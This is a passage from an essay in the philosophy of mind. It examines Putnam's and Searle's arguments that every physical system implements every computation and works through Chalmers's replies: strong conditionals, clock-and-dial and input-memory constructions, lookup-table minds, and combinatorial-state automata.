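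The second claim also differs from Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows the steps of a program for understanding Chinese and still doesn't understand it. Searle concluded that syntax is not enough for meaning, but he assumed that computers have a syntax. Someone could accept his conclusion and still hold that the brain is a digital computer whose symbols get their meaning in some other way. Searle argued against this position in 1990, and remarked that he should have seen the point ten years earlier.

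If computation needs an observer, a theory that treats the brain as a computer needs an account of who interprets the brain's states. An ordinary computer has users who interpret its states, but nobody inside the head does this for the brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed to explain away any such inner interpreter, or homunculus, by dividing its job among ever simpler homunculi. Multiplying six by eight, for example, becomes repeated addition, and addition becomes operations on binary digits that require no intelligence. Searle answers that even at the lowest level, a circuit handles 0s and 1s only if somebody interprets it that way.

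Chalmers replies that observers can choose only which of a system's computations to describe. They can treat the light switch as the parity machine, for instance, or as a one-state automaton. But if "lamp on" is Odd and a press is a 1, anyone who claims that a press keeps the lamp in Odd is wrong, whatever their interests. Chalmers concludes that computational descriptions are observer-relative only in this weak sense, and that the accuracy of each one is objective.

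The philosopher James Blackmon, in *Searle's Wall* (2013), argues that similar charges about motion and meaning lead to consequences that no one accepts. A parked car is at rest relative to the road and moves at about 30 kilometres a second relative to the Sun, but nobody infers that its speed is a matter of opinion, because the speed is a fact once we choose a frame of reference. Searle could reply that physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas no such rules connect one arbitrary labelling of a wall with another. This reply works for the labellings that Copeland rejects, but Chalmers's conditions exclude those too.

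Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, finds the terms of Searle's argument problematic but keeps part of it. He holds that a device is a digital computer because someone has assigned labels to its internal states. On this view, computers literally compute, but their computing is not a property for natural science to discover. Searle's wall would not be a computer until somebody labelled its states. The brain would seem not to be one either, since nobody has assigned labels to its states to make it work.

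Searle and Chalmers disagree less about the facts than this exchange suggests. Both accept that we can discover patterns in physical systems and that people choose which patterns to mention. Searle reserves the word "computation" for patterns that somebody interprets, while Chalmers uses it for the causal pattern itself. A functionalist could give up the word and say that having a mind depends on the right causal pattern. Searle's claim that computation is observer-relative gives no reason to reject this view.

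Searle separately objects that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material that carries it, and so explains nothing about how a brain works. He recognises that this fits poorly with how people ordinarily talk about computers. They say, for example, that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi and not emacs. Searle treats such explanations as references to what the programmers intended, and compares them to explaining the opening of a book by pointing out that it is *Anna Karenina*. But a technician who knew nothing about the programmers could press keys, learn how the machine's states depend on which keys are pressed, and predict the effect of a key that nobody had yet pressed. That looks like an explanation in terms of how the machine's states cause one another.

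## The counterfactual requirement and the clock-and-dial construction

Copeland rejected the labelled wall partly because the labels did not support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Most critics of Putnam's theorem raise the same objection about the rock, arguing that a mapping counts as an implementation only if the right counterfactuals are true. This objection defeats Putnam's proof as he wrote it, but Chalmers, who gave the most careful version of the objection, also found a way to repair the theorem.

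### Strong conditionals

The "whenever" clause of the simple mapping account can be read as a material conditional, which is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. On this reading, the clause is true of Putnam's rock, because until the run ended at 12:07, the rock was never in state a without going on to state b.

Chalmers thinks implementation requires a strong conditional: if the system were in p, it would go into q, however it came to be in p. He leaves open whether to make an exception for extraordinary surroundings. Some exception seems necessary, because a laptop in a furnace will not move to the next state of its program.

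Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. First, the transitions it did make were not reliable, as the boundary-condition objection showed, and a passing lorry would be enough to upset them. Sprevak points out that Putnam's construction gives no reason to think the mapping would still hold if the rock were a trillionth of a degree warmer, if one extra photon struck it, or if the Sun were a centimetre further away.

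The other failure concerns states the rock never visited. Take a four-state machine with the table A → B, B → A, C → D, D → A. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B and never reaches C or D, so Putnam's recipe provides no physical counterpart for C or D. One could pick two conditions that the rock was never in and map them to C and D. The material conditionals for C and D would then be true, but only because the rock was never in either condition. Nothing would support the strong conditional that the rock would go into D if it were in C.

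Chalmers therefore revises the definition. A physical system implements an inputless automaton during a given period if there is a mapping from its physical states onto the automaton's states such that, for every transition P → Q in the table, if the system is in a physical state that maps to P, this causes it to go into one that maps to Q. "Onto" means that every formal state has at least one physical counterpart. The conditional now covers every transition in the table, including those that the run doesn't use.

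Chalmers credits Joseph O'Rourke with the concise version of the objection, that Putnam matched a trace and not an automaton. Anything that implements the alternator and starts in A will go through ABABABA, but it doesn't follow that anything that goes through ABABABA implements the alternator. The four-state machine goes through the same sequence when it starts in A, so we can't tell from the sequence alone which of the two machines the rock is supposed to be running.

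### Lawful transitions and real causes

Putnam had already answered one objection of this kind in the body of his book. On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis of causation, state a causes state b only if the system would not have gone into b had it not been in a. There are many ways of not being in a, and Lewis chooses among them by asking which possible worlds are most similar to ours. As we have seen, Putnam thought this notion of similarity too vague to be useful.

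Chalmers replies that he doesn't need Lewis's counterfactual. He needs to know only what happens when the system is in state a, in all situations or perhaps most, however little they resemble the actual one. In effect, he requires the transition to be lawful. Gravity is a law because bodies with the right masses attract each other under any circumstances. A force that appeared only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, would not count as lawful.

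This answer removes the need to compare possible worlds, though "perhaps in most of them" is still somewhat vague. Sprevak expects what counts as reliable to vary with context. That seems tolerable, since engineers rate a bridge for forty tonnes without listing every earthquake that would bring it down, and the rating still distinguishes strong bridges from weak ones.

Chrisley reaches a similar conclusion by way of causation. He argues that Putnam's notion of causation is too weak and explains why computation needs a stronger one. In an animation of a Turing machine on a computer screen, the pictures correspond one to one with the machine's states and appear in the right order, yet we would say that the screen depicts a Turing machine, not that it is one. Chrisley argues that this is because the picture of one state doesn't produce the picture of the next.

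An anonymous reviewer of Chrisley's paper suggested that the same holds of the bits in the computer's memory and the voltages in its circuits, so that there is only depiction at every level. Chrisley answers that some complicated set of states in the processor, memory and wiring must cause one another. Otherwise it would be a fluke that the computer, under a fixed interpretation of its voltages, could reliably simulate a particular Turing machine. He adds that we use computational descriptions to predict and explain, which we could not do if they carried no information about causes.

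Chrisley also passes on a worry from Brian Smith that affects this defence. If causation depends on similarity between possible worlds, and that similarity depends on what people think or mean, then an account of computation that relied on causation could not explain all thought and meaning without circularity. Chalmers's lawful transitions seem to avoid this problem, since they involve no judgement of similarity.

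### A clock and a dial

Giunti (2017), in *What is a Physical Realization of a Computational System?*, gives a common verdict on Putnam's and Searle's arguments, calling them "clearly flawed" and citing Chalmers's 1996 paper. According to Sprevak, philosophers once generally assumed that counterfactuals decisively refuted the triviality arguments, and Chalmers himself at first presented counterfactuals as doing "all the work". But in the paper Giunti cites, Chalmers also shows that a system needs only two simple parts to satisfy every strong conditional and still implement every inputless automaton.

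The construction uses a reliable clock, like Bishop's counting machine, to deal with the unreliable transitions, and a dial to deal with the states that the run never visits. "Dial" is Chalmers's name for a part that has as many different states as we need and stays in whichever state it is put into.

An ordinary rock may have both a clock and a dial. If it contains a little uranium-238, the number of uranium-238 atoms left can serve as the clock, because it falls by one at a time whatever the weather. The steps vary in length, but an automaton's table doesn't specify how long a step takes. For the dial, Chalmers suggests marks on the rock. One scratch could be setting 1, two scratches setting 2, and so on.

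Let [i, j] be the physical state in which the clock is in its i-th state and the dial is at setting j. Because the clock moves on and the dial does not, a system in [1, 1] goes to [2, 1], then [3, 1], and so on. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone from [1, 2] to [2, 2] to [3, 2]. To make the rock implement the four-state machine, suppose that the dial is actually at 1 and that the machine starts in A. We map [1, 1] to A, [2, 1] to B, and each later state to the next state in the machine's trace. This leaves no physical states mapped to C or D, so we map [1, 2] to C and use the machine's table to map the states that follow it.

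| Clock state | Dial at 1 (the actual run) | Dial at 2 (never happens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | A | A |

The second column of formal states covers D as well as C, because D follows C in the table. Collecting the entries gives the physical counterpart of each formal state:

- A corresponds to [1, 1] or [3, 1] or [5, 1] or [3, 2] or [5, 2]
- B corresponds to [2, 1] or [4, 1] or [4, 2]
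- C corresponds to [1, 2]
- D corresponds to [2, 2]

We can now check the strong conditionals. If the rock were in C, it would be in [1, 2], with two scratches and the clock in its first state. The next decay would take it to [2, 2], which is D. If it were in D, the next decay would take it to [3, 2], which is A. If it were in B, it would be in one of three states, and the next decay would take it to [3, 1], [5, 1] or [5, 2], all of which map to A. From A, the clock takes [1, 1], [3, 1] and [3, 2] to states that map to B. Passing lorries don't affect these transitions. We have checked everything except the entries for clock state 5.

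The general proof follows the same steps. For each dial setting j, choose a starting state qⱼ of the automaton, and map [i, j] to the state that the automaton reaches from qⱼ after i − 1 steps. A system in [i, j] always goes to [i + 1, j], which maps to the state reached after i steps, the successor the table requires. Let q₁ be the automaton's actual starting state. If some formal states never occur with the dial at 1, choose one of them as q₂ and assign it to [1, 2]. If any are still left, assign one to [1, 3], and continue until none remain. (The paper prints [3, 1] instead of [1, 3], which must be a slip, because the actual run has already used [3, 1].) Each new setting covers at least one new formal state, so an automaton with m states needs at most m settings. Every physical system that contains a clock and a dial therefore implements every inputless automaton.

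### The last tick

The exception is the end of the run. In the table above, [5, 1] and [5, 2] both map to A, so the rock should go from each of them into B. But the mapping stops at clock state 5, so the construction does not establish what the rock does next. Adding a sixth clock state would leave the same problem at that state.

Chalmers solves this problem by giving the clock an infinite sequence of states, so that each formal state corresponds to an infinite disjunction of physical ones. He thinks this is not especially unrealistic, because most continuous systems probably contain such clocks. The uranium in the rock is not such a clock, because it will run out. A defender of the construction could also point out that Chalmers's definition applies to a given period, and that every laptop eventually reaches a state from which it no longer follows its program. If a laptop can implement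 its program despite eventually breaking, it is hard to see why a rock could not implement a computation despite its clock eventually stopping.

The clock must not repeat its states. Mallah, in his summary of the argument in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, defines a clock as something that reliably increments a non-repeating variable. If the clock returned from its last state to its first with the dial at 2, the rock would go back to [1, 2], which is C, and no line of the four-state table leads to C. A watch that shows only hours, minutes and seconds would therefore work for less than twelve hours at a stretch, which limits Sprevak's remark that one can add a clock and a dial to any system by putting a wristwatch inside it.

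Sprevak thinks almost every system we are interested in already has a clock and a dial. Any lawlike sequence of changes inside the system could be the clock, and he suggests its whole path through phase space could be the dial. That choice of dial is doubtful for an open system, because an outside disturbance can push the system onto a different path, and a dial has to keep its setting. But a scratch could serve as the dial instead, and almost all solid objects have some mark that lasts longer than the run.

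### Lines and loops

Chalmers accepts the result and attributes it to the simplicity of inputless automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states, each with exactly one successor, so from any starting state it must eventually repeat a state and then cycle forever. Its table is therefore a set of unbranching lines that end in loops, though some lines may join. In the four-state machine, C leads to D, and D leads into the loop of A and B. A clock provides an unbranching line of states and a dial provides as many such lines as we like, so it is no surprise that the two together can implement any inputless automaton.

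Chalmers concludes that inputless automata are the wrong sort of thing to specify a mind. A person would have gone through a different sequence of states if things around them had gone differently, and Chalmers thinks a description that omits this leaves out something vital. A videotape of his life, or a wind-up toy, might go through the same sequence as he does without being a cognitive system. The table of an automaton with inputs can represent this sensitivity to surroundings, because one state can have several successors. Bishop, however, denies that possibilities that are never realised can matter to experience.

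One might object that a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed may have no inputs or outputs but still have a mind. Chalmers answers that such a person does implement an automaton with inputs, but isn't currently receiving any. We only have to draw the system's boundary further in, and treat stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the input instead of light. If something did stimulate the person's visual cortex, their internal state would change in complex ways. The reply is plausible, but it means that what counts as an input depends on where we draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, which in this case is inside the person's head.

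Chalmers answers Putnam's proof but concedes most of his theorem. The proof fails because it doesn't show what a system would do in other circumstances, and it establishes nothing about unvisited states. Chalmers says the theorem still holds "in only a slightly weakened form", covering systems with a clock and a dial rather than all ordinary open systems. Anyone who held that a mind is an inputless automaton would therefore have to accept that a scratched rock containing some uranium has every mind.

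Few functionalists held this, because they had defined mental states partly by what causes them and what behaviour they lead to. The important question for them is whether a similar construction works for richer machines. As Sprevak describes Chalmers's position, it is tolerable for the simple automata to be trivial if the architectures that cognitive science uses are not. But strong conditionals alone can no longer guarantee non-triviality, since the clock and the dial satisfy them all.

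## Automata with inputs and outputs

A rock can't take in a 1 or output "odd", so Putnam did not extend his claim about rocks to automata with inputs and outputs. He argued instead for a second theorem, that any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton that would give the same outputs for those inputs. This is the version that threatens most functionalists' views.

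### Putnam's second theorem

Putnam's example, which Hemmo and Shenker quote, is an object that receives the string 111111 at 12:00 and prints 11 at 12:07. Many different machines would do the same. One might divide the number of 1s by three, another might subtract four, and another might print two 1s whatever it received. Whichever machine we choose, we can list the states it would pass through in those seven minutes and pair them with the object's seven interval states, just as Putnam did with the rock and the alternator. The object then starts with the right input, goes through the right states in the right order and prints the right output. By this reasoning it implements all three machines at once.

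In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block says that functionalism differs from behaviourism because functionalists define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states. If Putnam's second theorem is true, they gain nothing by doing so, because anything that behaves as if it had the right inner organisation does have it.

The theorem lets us group inner states as we please, but it holds inputs and outputs fixed, as functionalists had done from the start. *The Nature of Mental States*, by Putnam, took the physical form of an organism's sense organs and motor organs as given. A functional definition may explain pain by way of anxiety, and anxiety by way of other inner states, but it applies to physical creatures only because some of its terms refer to things like pressure on the skin or the movement of a hand. We can also observe these things without knowing how the creature works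 inside. If we could also map inputs however we liked, rocks would again count as implementations, as they do under Scheutz's labelling.

### Inputs that never came

Chalmers extends his definition of implementation to these machines. For every line (S, I) → (S′, O′) of the table, if the system is in a physical state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, this must cause it to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O′. This conditional is strong, so it also covers combinations of state and input that never occurred.

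Suppose a device announces parity correctly and also contains a clock. Some other part of the device must track parity for the announcements to be correct, and the question is whether the clock also implements the parity machine. In the actual run, the device receives 1, 1, 0, 1, and Putnam's recipe maps the clock's first five states, c₁ to c₅, to Even, Odd, Even, Even, Odd. If the second input had been 0, the parity machine would have stayed in Odd, but the clock would still have moved from c₂ to c₃. The device would then have announced "odd" while its clock was in a state that maps to Even.

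Regrouping the clock's states doesn't help. The clock is in c₃ after both the inputs 1, 1 and the inputs 1, 0, but the machine should be in Even after the first sequence and Odd after the second, and no mapping can assign c₃ to both. Adding a dial doesn't help either, because its setting stays the same whatever the input.

### A record of every input

Chalmers repairs the construction by adding a part he calls an input memory, which goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. It could be a roll of paper on which the device prints each input as it arrives. Different input histories produce different rolls, so the conflict over c₃ can't arise.

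A roll maps to the formal state the automaton reaches when it starts in its initial state and receives the inputs on the roll. The table lists these states for the parity machine and for the machine that counts 1s modulo 4.

| Inputs on the roll | Parity machine | Four-state counter | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Even | 0 | |
| 1 | Odd | 1 | "odd" |
| 11 | Even | 2 | "even" |
| 110 | Even | 2 | "even" |
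| 1101 | Odd | 3 | "odd" |
| 10 (never happened) | Odd | 1 | "odd" |
| 101 (never happened) | Even | 2 | "even" |

The physical counterpart of Odd is an endless disjunction: the roll reads 1, or 01, or 10, or 111, and so on. Every roll in it contains an odd number of 1s. Adding a 0 keeps the number odd and adding a 1 makes it even, so both lines of the table for Odd hold for every such roll, whether or not the device ever printed it. The same check works for Even and for all eight lines of the counter's table, so the device implements the counter even if no part of it counts to four.

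For formal states that no sequence of inputs reaches, Chalmers again uses the dial. He writes the physical states as [j, i₁, …, iₙ], where j is the dial setting and the rest is the record of inputs, and assigns each unreached state to a blank record with the dial at a new setting. This step needs more care than he gives it, because the device must give the right outputs for every dial setting that the mapping uses. Suppose the parity machine has a third state, Reverse, which leads to Odd on a 0 and to Even on a 1, and which no state leads to. We map a blank roll with the dial at 2 to Reverse. If a 0 then came in, the device would be in a state that maps to Odd and would have to announce "odd", but a device whose announcements don't depend on its dial would announce "even". This problem does not arise if the inputs reach every state, or if the output never varies.

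### The prime tester

In the most striking case, the output never varies. Chalmers compares two automata. One outputs zero on every input. The other calculates exhaustively whether a given number is prime, but it outputs zero at every step and again at the end, whether or not the number is prime.

For example, suppose the second machine accepts numbers up to 100 and tries 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors, one at each step. A device that prints only zeros but keeps a roll of its inputs is given a 9 followed by two blanks. The roll with just the 9 maps to the state "trying 2 on 9", the roll with one blank added maps to "trying 3 on 9", and the roll with two blanks maps to "9 is not prime". If the input were a 7 followed by five blanks, the successive rolls would map to trying 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and then to "7 is prime".

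All the strong conditionals hold, so the device that prints zeros implements the prime tester. Yet it does no division, and anyone who wants to know which rolls map to "7 is prime" has to do the division themselves. The labels on the rolls do support counterfactuals, however, unlike those on Copeland's wall.

Chalmers calls this result "quite counterintuitive" but thinks it is unavoidable given this definition and these automata. He considers adding a condition of causal relevance, since the device would output the same zeros without its roll. He doubts that this would work, because some automata perform complex calculations but always output zero. A genuine prime tester of this kind would also fail the condition, because its calculation makes no difference to its output.

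The result brings functionalism close to behaviourism. According to Chalmers, anyone with the right behaviour implements the right automaton if they carry a video camera to record their inputs and a dial in their pocket. A functionalist who thinks that two people could behave alike and have different minds would probably not accept that the difference depends on whether they carry a camera and a dial.

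### A bucket as a memory

An input memory must keep every history distinct for as long as the computation lasts. Some ordinary systems do part of this. Kirby's *Putnamizing the Liquid State* (2009) compares Putnam's construction with reservoir computing, a way of building neural networks. The inputs disturb a complicated system with fixed connections, the reservoir, and training adjusts only a simple layer of artificial neurons to produce the right output from the reservoir's state. Because that state depends on past inputs, the output layer receives information about them without having to store it.

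The reservoir is often a random neural network, but in 2003 Fernando and Sojakka used water. They stood a transparent tank on an overhead projector, used weights to make waves at eight points, and read the interference patterns from the projected image. Kirby notes the resemblance to Hinckfuss's pail.

The water falls short of an input memory because its ripples die away. After the first splash has faded, two histories that differ only in their first input leave the water in practically the same state, and no mapping can reliably separate them. Parity is hard for the water, since the first 1 matters as much as the latest. Other reservoirs do better at it. Kirby reports that in 1988 Gallant and King trained a network with a reservoir of only ten cells on the parity task. If each cell is either on or off, ten cells have 1,024 joint states, fewer than the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven inputs,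 so the network could not have kept every history distinct. It only needed to distinguish histories with an odd number of 1s from those with an even number.

The mapping is also more constrained than in Chalmers's construction, which allows any pairing and doesn't require anyone to build it. In a reservoir computer, a layer of neurons has to group the reservoir's states physically, and training corrects the layer when its outputs are wrong. Two training runs may group the states differently, so some arbitrariness remains. But Kirby concludes that there is "no room for a hermeneutic demon", his name for an imaginary interpreter who can read any program into a pail of water.

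### Lookup tables and minimal automata

A device can also have an input memory without writing anything down, if it works from a table that lists in advance what to do after every possible history. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a famous machine of this kind, which answers questions as an intelligent person would, but only by looking up its replies. Block argues that the machine is not intelligent, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, even though only one of them is intelligent.

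In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar (2026) describes a robot, known as Blockhead, whose brain is a computer running a workbook of spreadsheets. Each row of a sheet lists a possible state of the body's senses, the signal to send to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. At every moment the computer finds the row for the current sensory state in the open sheet, sends that row's signal and opens the next sheet.

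The first sheet of a workbook that outputs parity might have two rows. If the input is 0, the output is "even" and sheet 2 is next; if it is 1, the output is "odd" and sheet 3 is next. If no two rows lead to the same sheet, a workbook for twenty inputs needs 2²⁰ − 1 sheets, just over a million. (Two sheets would be enough if they could refer back to themselves and each other.) Only one sequence of inputs leads to each sheet, so the number of the open sheet records all the inputs so far and serves as an input memory. Chalmers's mapping therefore applies, and the workbook implements the four-state counter along with every other automaton that gives the same outputs. If implementing some automaton is enough for having a mind, a lookup table with the same behaviour has that mind.

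Chalmers adds that any table in our world is finite and that the strong conditionals fail at its last entries, though he asks whether a human being with a finite lifetime is any better off. Pelczar notes that a table covering a human life would need more resources than the physical universe contains, so it could not exist. Chalmers still finds it troubling that even an infinite table would be as conscious as we are.

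*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, the machine is not a case of intelligent behaviour without intelligence, and a behaviourist can agree that it has no mind.

Chalmers offers another argument for the behaviourist conclusion that needs neither input memories nor strange mappings. If we merge every pair of states that would give the same outputs for all future inputs, any finite-state automaton reduces to the smallest automaton with the same behaviour. In the four-state counter, merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives the parity machine. All the states of the prime tester merge into one. Two automata with the same behaviour reduce to the same smallest automaton, so a system that implements either of them also implements the smallest one.

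He then adds the principle that if a system implements two automata that are both sufficient to produce its behaviour, and the more complex one implements the simpler, the system's cognitive properties come from the simpler one, because the rest is implementational detail. It follows that any two systems that behave alike have the same cognitive properties. The argument depends on this principle, and the prime tester gives a reason to doubt it. Under the principle, that machine's whole calculation is implementational detail, so someone who believes that silent calculation can be a kind of thinking will reject it. Chalmers concludes that functionalists who want to avoid behaviourism must reject either this principle or the idea that cognition is based on finite-state automata.

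### Accepting the outcome

Putnam thought the collapse into behaviourism was a reason to give up functionalism, and Hemmo and Shenker agree. They reject the proposal that a brain's computation is whichever one matches its effects on the muscles, at the junctions where nerve endings meet muscle fibres. These junctions have many physical properties, which vary along with different properties of the brain, and only our interest in behaviour singles out the usual ones. They therefore conclude that the proposal is another form of behaviourism. They prefer to identify each type of mental state with a physical property of the brain. This gives a definite answer but rules out multiple realizability, since a mollusc without the physical property identical with our pain could not have the same type of mental state.

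Pelczar accepts something close to the outcome that Putnam thought absurd. He defends input-output functionalism, the view that any system with the same input-output properties as your brain has the same mental properties, regardless of its internal processes. In his view, Blockhead has beliefs and desires and would have conscious experience just like a human being's.

Pelczar denies that this is behaviourism, which concerns the dispositions of the body. A completely paralysed person has no such dispositions but may still have beliefs. He looks at the neurons at the edge of the brain, those that receive signals from the body and those that send signals to it, and at how the states of the second group depend on those of the first. A paralysed person's brain keeps these dependencies, and so does a brain in a vat. If surgeons reconnected a sane man's brain to his body so that he behaved as if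 he were insane, the dependencies would be unchanged, and so would his beliefs.

Pelczar's main argument has two premises. The first is that our cognitive features are the ones primarily responsible for the behaviour that we take as evidence of a mind. The second is that the features primarily responsible for that behaviour are input-output features of the brain. He counts features as primarily responsible for behaviour if they are typically its immediate causes, which makes the second premise hard to dispute. The first is more doubtful, because a functionalist who locates beliefs deeper in the brain can say that they cause behaviour through its input-output features. Pelczar admits that the premise is only a platitude, but replies that his opponents have given no good reason to think that anything deeper is necessary. Some point out, for example, that Blockhead's method of search is hopelessly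 inefficient. He answers that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep a viable temperature, and nobody concludes that they don't regulate it.

Pelczar makes a weaker claim about consciousness, that the laws of nature guarantee the same experience to brains with the same input-output properties. He imagines a switch that replaces someone's visual cortex with a workbook that has the same input-output properties, and then puts the cortex back. Flipping the switch doesn't affect the edge of the brain, so on his account the person's beliefs stay the same. If their visual experience came and went, they would fail to notice despite being sane and sober, which he thinks is impossible. But someone who rejects his account of belief can answer that the beliefs come and go too.

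According to Pelczar, a device's input-output behaviour determines which mind, if any, the device has. His view would make Putnam's theorem harmless, since all the automata that a device implements because of its input memory have the same input-output behaviour. Pelczar does not rely on the theorem himself.

Chalmers still holds that inner structure matters, but concludes that finite-state automata are the wrong way to describe it. The state of such an automaton is a single item without parts, so a roll of paper can stand in for it. A brain's state consists of the states of billions of interacting neurons, and he wants a formalism that requires a similar structure in anything that implements it.

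## Automata whose states have parts

Chalmers proposes a formalism called the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). Its state is a list of parts, written [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and each part can take finitely many values. An FSA has one table for its whole state, but a CSA has a rule for each part, which gives that part's next value from the current values of all the parts and the input. Chalmers compares the parts to the squares of a Turing machine's tape, or to the cells of a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to the states of its neighbours.

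One CSA, here called the tally machine, has three parts, each either on (1) or off (0). It receives a 0 or a 1 as input at each step. Its next state depends on the sum of the input and the three current values. The first part will be on if the sum is at least one, the second if it is at least two, and the third if it is at least three.

| State now | Input | Total | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
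| [0, 0, 0] | 1 | 1 | [1, 0, 0] |
| [1, 0, 0] | 0 | 1 | [1, 0, 0] |
| [1, 0, 0] | 1 | 2 | [1, 1, 0] |
| [1, 1, 0] | 1 | 3 | [1, 1, 1] |
| [0, 1, 0] | 0 | 1 | [1, 0, 0] |

Starting from [0, 0, 0], the machine counts the 1s it receives, up to three. It never reaches [0, 1, 0] from there, but its rules cover that state too, as the last line shows. Three lamps implement the tally machine if each has a circuit that adds up the input and the states of all three lamps.

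### What a CSA requires of a physical system

An FSA can do anything that a finite CSA can. The tally machine has eight possible states, so we could number them and write out one table for the whole machine. Sprevak describes a way to number states using primes, in which [a, b, c] becomes 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. This turns [1, 0, 1] into 10 and [1, 1, 0] into 6, and no two states get the same number.

According to Chalmers, a physical system implements a CSA if we can divide it into parts, each occupying its own region of the system, and map the physical states of each part to the values of the corresponding part of the CSA so that certain conditionals hold. These are the strong conditionals he required for FSAs, but they now apply to combinations of the parts' physical states, including combinations that never occur.

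These conditions exclude the device that prints only zeros and keeps a roll of its inputs. That device implemented the prime tester when we described the tester as an FSA. Suppose we describe the tester as a CSA with three parts: the number under test, the divisor being tried, and a flag that comes on if any divisor works. The first entry on the roll can stand for the number, and the stretch of blanks after it can stand for the divisor. But nothing on the roll can stand for the flag, because the device adds the same blanks whether the number is 9 or 7. The flag must come on after the tester tries 3 if the number is 9, and must stay off if the number is 7.

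The formalism also gives Chalmers another answer to the case of the person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. A CSA can have a complex structure without any inputs, because each part's next value depends on the other parts. The person's neurons would still respond to one another in many different ways, and Chalmers can say that the person has a mind because of this organisation.

He claims that his account extends to other kinds of computation, because we can redescribe them as CSAs. For a Turing machine, one entry in the list gives the state of the read-write head, and each of the others gives the contents of one square of the tape. Sprevak objects that this loses distinctions that matter to computer scientists. A Turing machine keeps its control mechanism separate from its data, and its head has to pass over thousands of squares to get from square 1 to square 15,000. In the CSA,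 the head and the squares are entries in a single list, and any entry can affect any other in one step.

One could mark some entries as data and others as control, but other types of computer divide up the work differently and would need different marks. Sprevak thinks the account would then rely mainly on these marks. He also mentions MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement, which uses continuous quantities and has no common clock. Chalmers concedes that a discrete CSA might not capture the organisation on which minds depend. These are good reasons to doubt that anything that implements the translated CSA thereby works like a Turing machine. They aren't reasons to think that a wall could implement the CSA, so they don't support Putnam's argument.

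### Three rolls of paper

One might try to show that CSAs are trivial to implement by giving each part its own input memory. In the tally machine, we could replace each lamp with a roll of paper, initially blank, on which a printer records every input. If the rolls read a, b and c, the input I changes them to aI, bI and cI. We map the first roll to "on" if it contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and the third if it contains at least three.

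This works as long as the three rolls carry the same record. After the inputs 1, 0, 1, each roll reads 101, which maps to "on" for the first two parts and "off" for the third, so the machine is in the correct state, [1, 1, 0].

But the rolls are separate objects, and the strong conditionals cover every combination of their contents. Suppose the first roll reads 00, the second 11 and the third 00. This combination maps to [0, 1, 0], and on an input of 0 the tally machine should go to [1, 0, 0]. After that input, the rolls read 000, 110 and 000, which still maps to [0, 1, 0].

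No other choice of readings to stand for "on" and "off" would help, because what happens to one roll never depends on the others. The first roll changes from 00 to 000 whatever is printed on the second. But the first part should stay off if all three parts were off, and come on if only the second was on, so 000 would have to mean both "off" and "on".

### The strings that triple

Chalmers avoids this problem by making every part record the entire previous state and the input. If the parts hold the strings a, b and c and the input is I, then all three parts next hold the string abcI. He writes this as [a, b, c] → [abcI, abcI, abcI].

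When we run the tally machine this way, each part starts with one symbol, 0 for off or 1 for on. Suppose the starting state is [0, 1, 0] and the input is 0. Each part then holds the string 0100. The total is one, so we map this string to "on" in the first part and "off" in the other two, which gives [1, 0, 0]. If the next input is 1, each part holds 0100 0100 0100 1. The first group came from the first part, where it meant "on", and the next two came from the second and third parts, where it meant "off". With the new input the total is two, so the state is [1, 1, 0].

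Combining strings from different histories no longer causes a conflict, because the next string records any combination exactly and so never needs two values in the same part. (If the strings could differ in length, they would also need marks to show where one ends and the next begins.) All the strong conditionals hold, and the three parts occupy separate regions. But the device only copies strings, so anyone who wants to know its formal state has to do the adding.

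The drawback is that the strings grow exponentially. Each string contains three earlier strings, so its length goes from 1 symbol to 4, then 13, then 40, and reaches 88,573 after ten steps. Chalmers ignores the extra symbol for the input and calculates that 100 steps multiply the length by 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even at one symbol per atom, the strings would need more atoms than that before step 170.

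A machine with more parts runs out of room sooner. Chalmers considers a machine with n parts, each with k possible values. If every part has to register the exact values of all the parts, each part needs kⁿ possible values at the next step, and k to the power n² at the step after that. The space needed to store one of kᵐ values is proportional to m, so each step multiplies the space a part needs by n. A machine with a billion parts, far fewer than the neurons in a human brain, would need more symbols by its eighth step than there are atoms in the observable universe.

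Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system implements a complex CSA in this way. Whether a system could implement a small machine this way depends on the length of the run. A cheap memory chip could hold the strings for ten steps of the tally machine, and if ten steps were enough for implementation, the chip would count as implementing the machine without adding anything up. For a CSA as large as a brain, no physical system could hold the strings for even ten steps.

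The false implementation is still logically possible, since a large enough universe could contain the strings. Chalmers thinks that such a system lacks the right causal structure and should not count, and he admits that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. Alternatively, one could accept that a system so large contains every computation, much as the library in Borges's "The Library of Babel" contains every possible book. The system would then also contain minds if computational sufficiency is logically necessary. If sufficiency is only a law of nature, it implies nothing about a system that could not exist in nature.

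### Separate regions

If Chalmers dropped the requirement of separate regions, a single roll of paper would be enough, with no tripling. A device with an input memory and a dial implements the eight-state FSA that corresponds to the tally machine, which has no outputs. We can count the first part as on when the roll contains at least one 1, the second when it contains at least two, and the third when it contains at least three. The dial provides counterparts for states that no inputs lead to from the start, such as [0, 1, 0]. All three "parts" are ways of classifying the same roll and dial, so nobody can combine a first part from one history with a second part from another.

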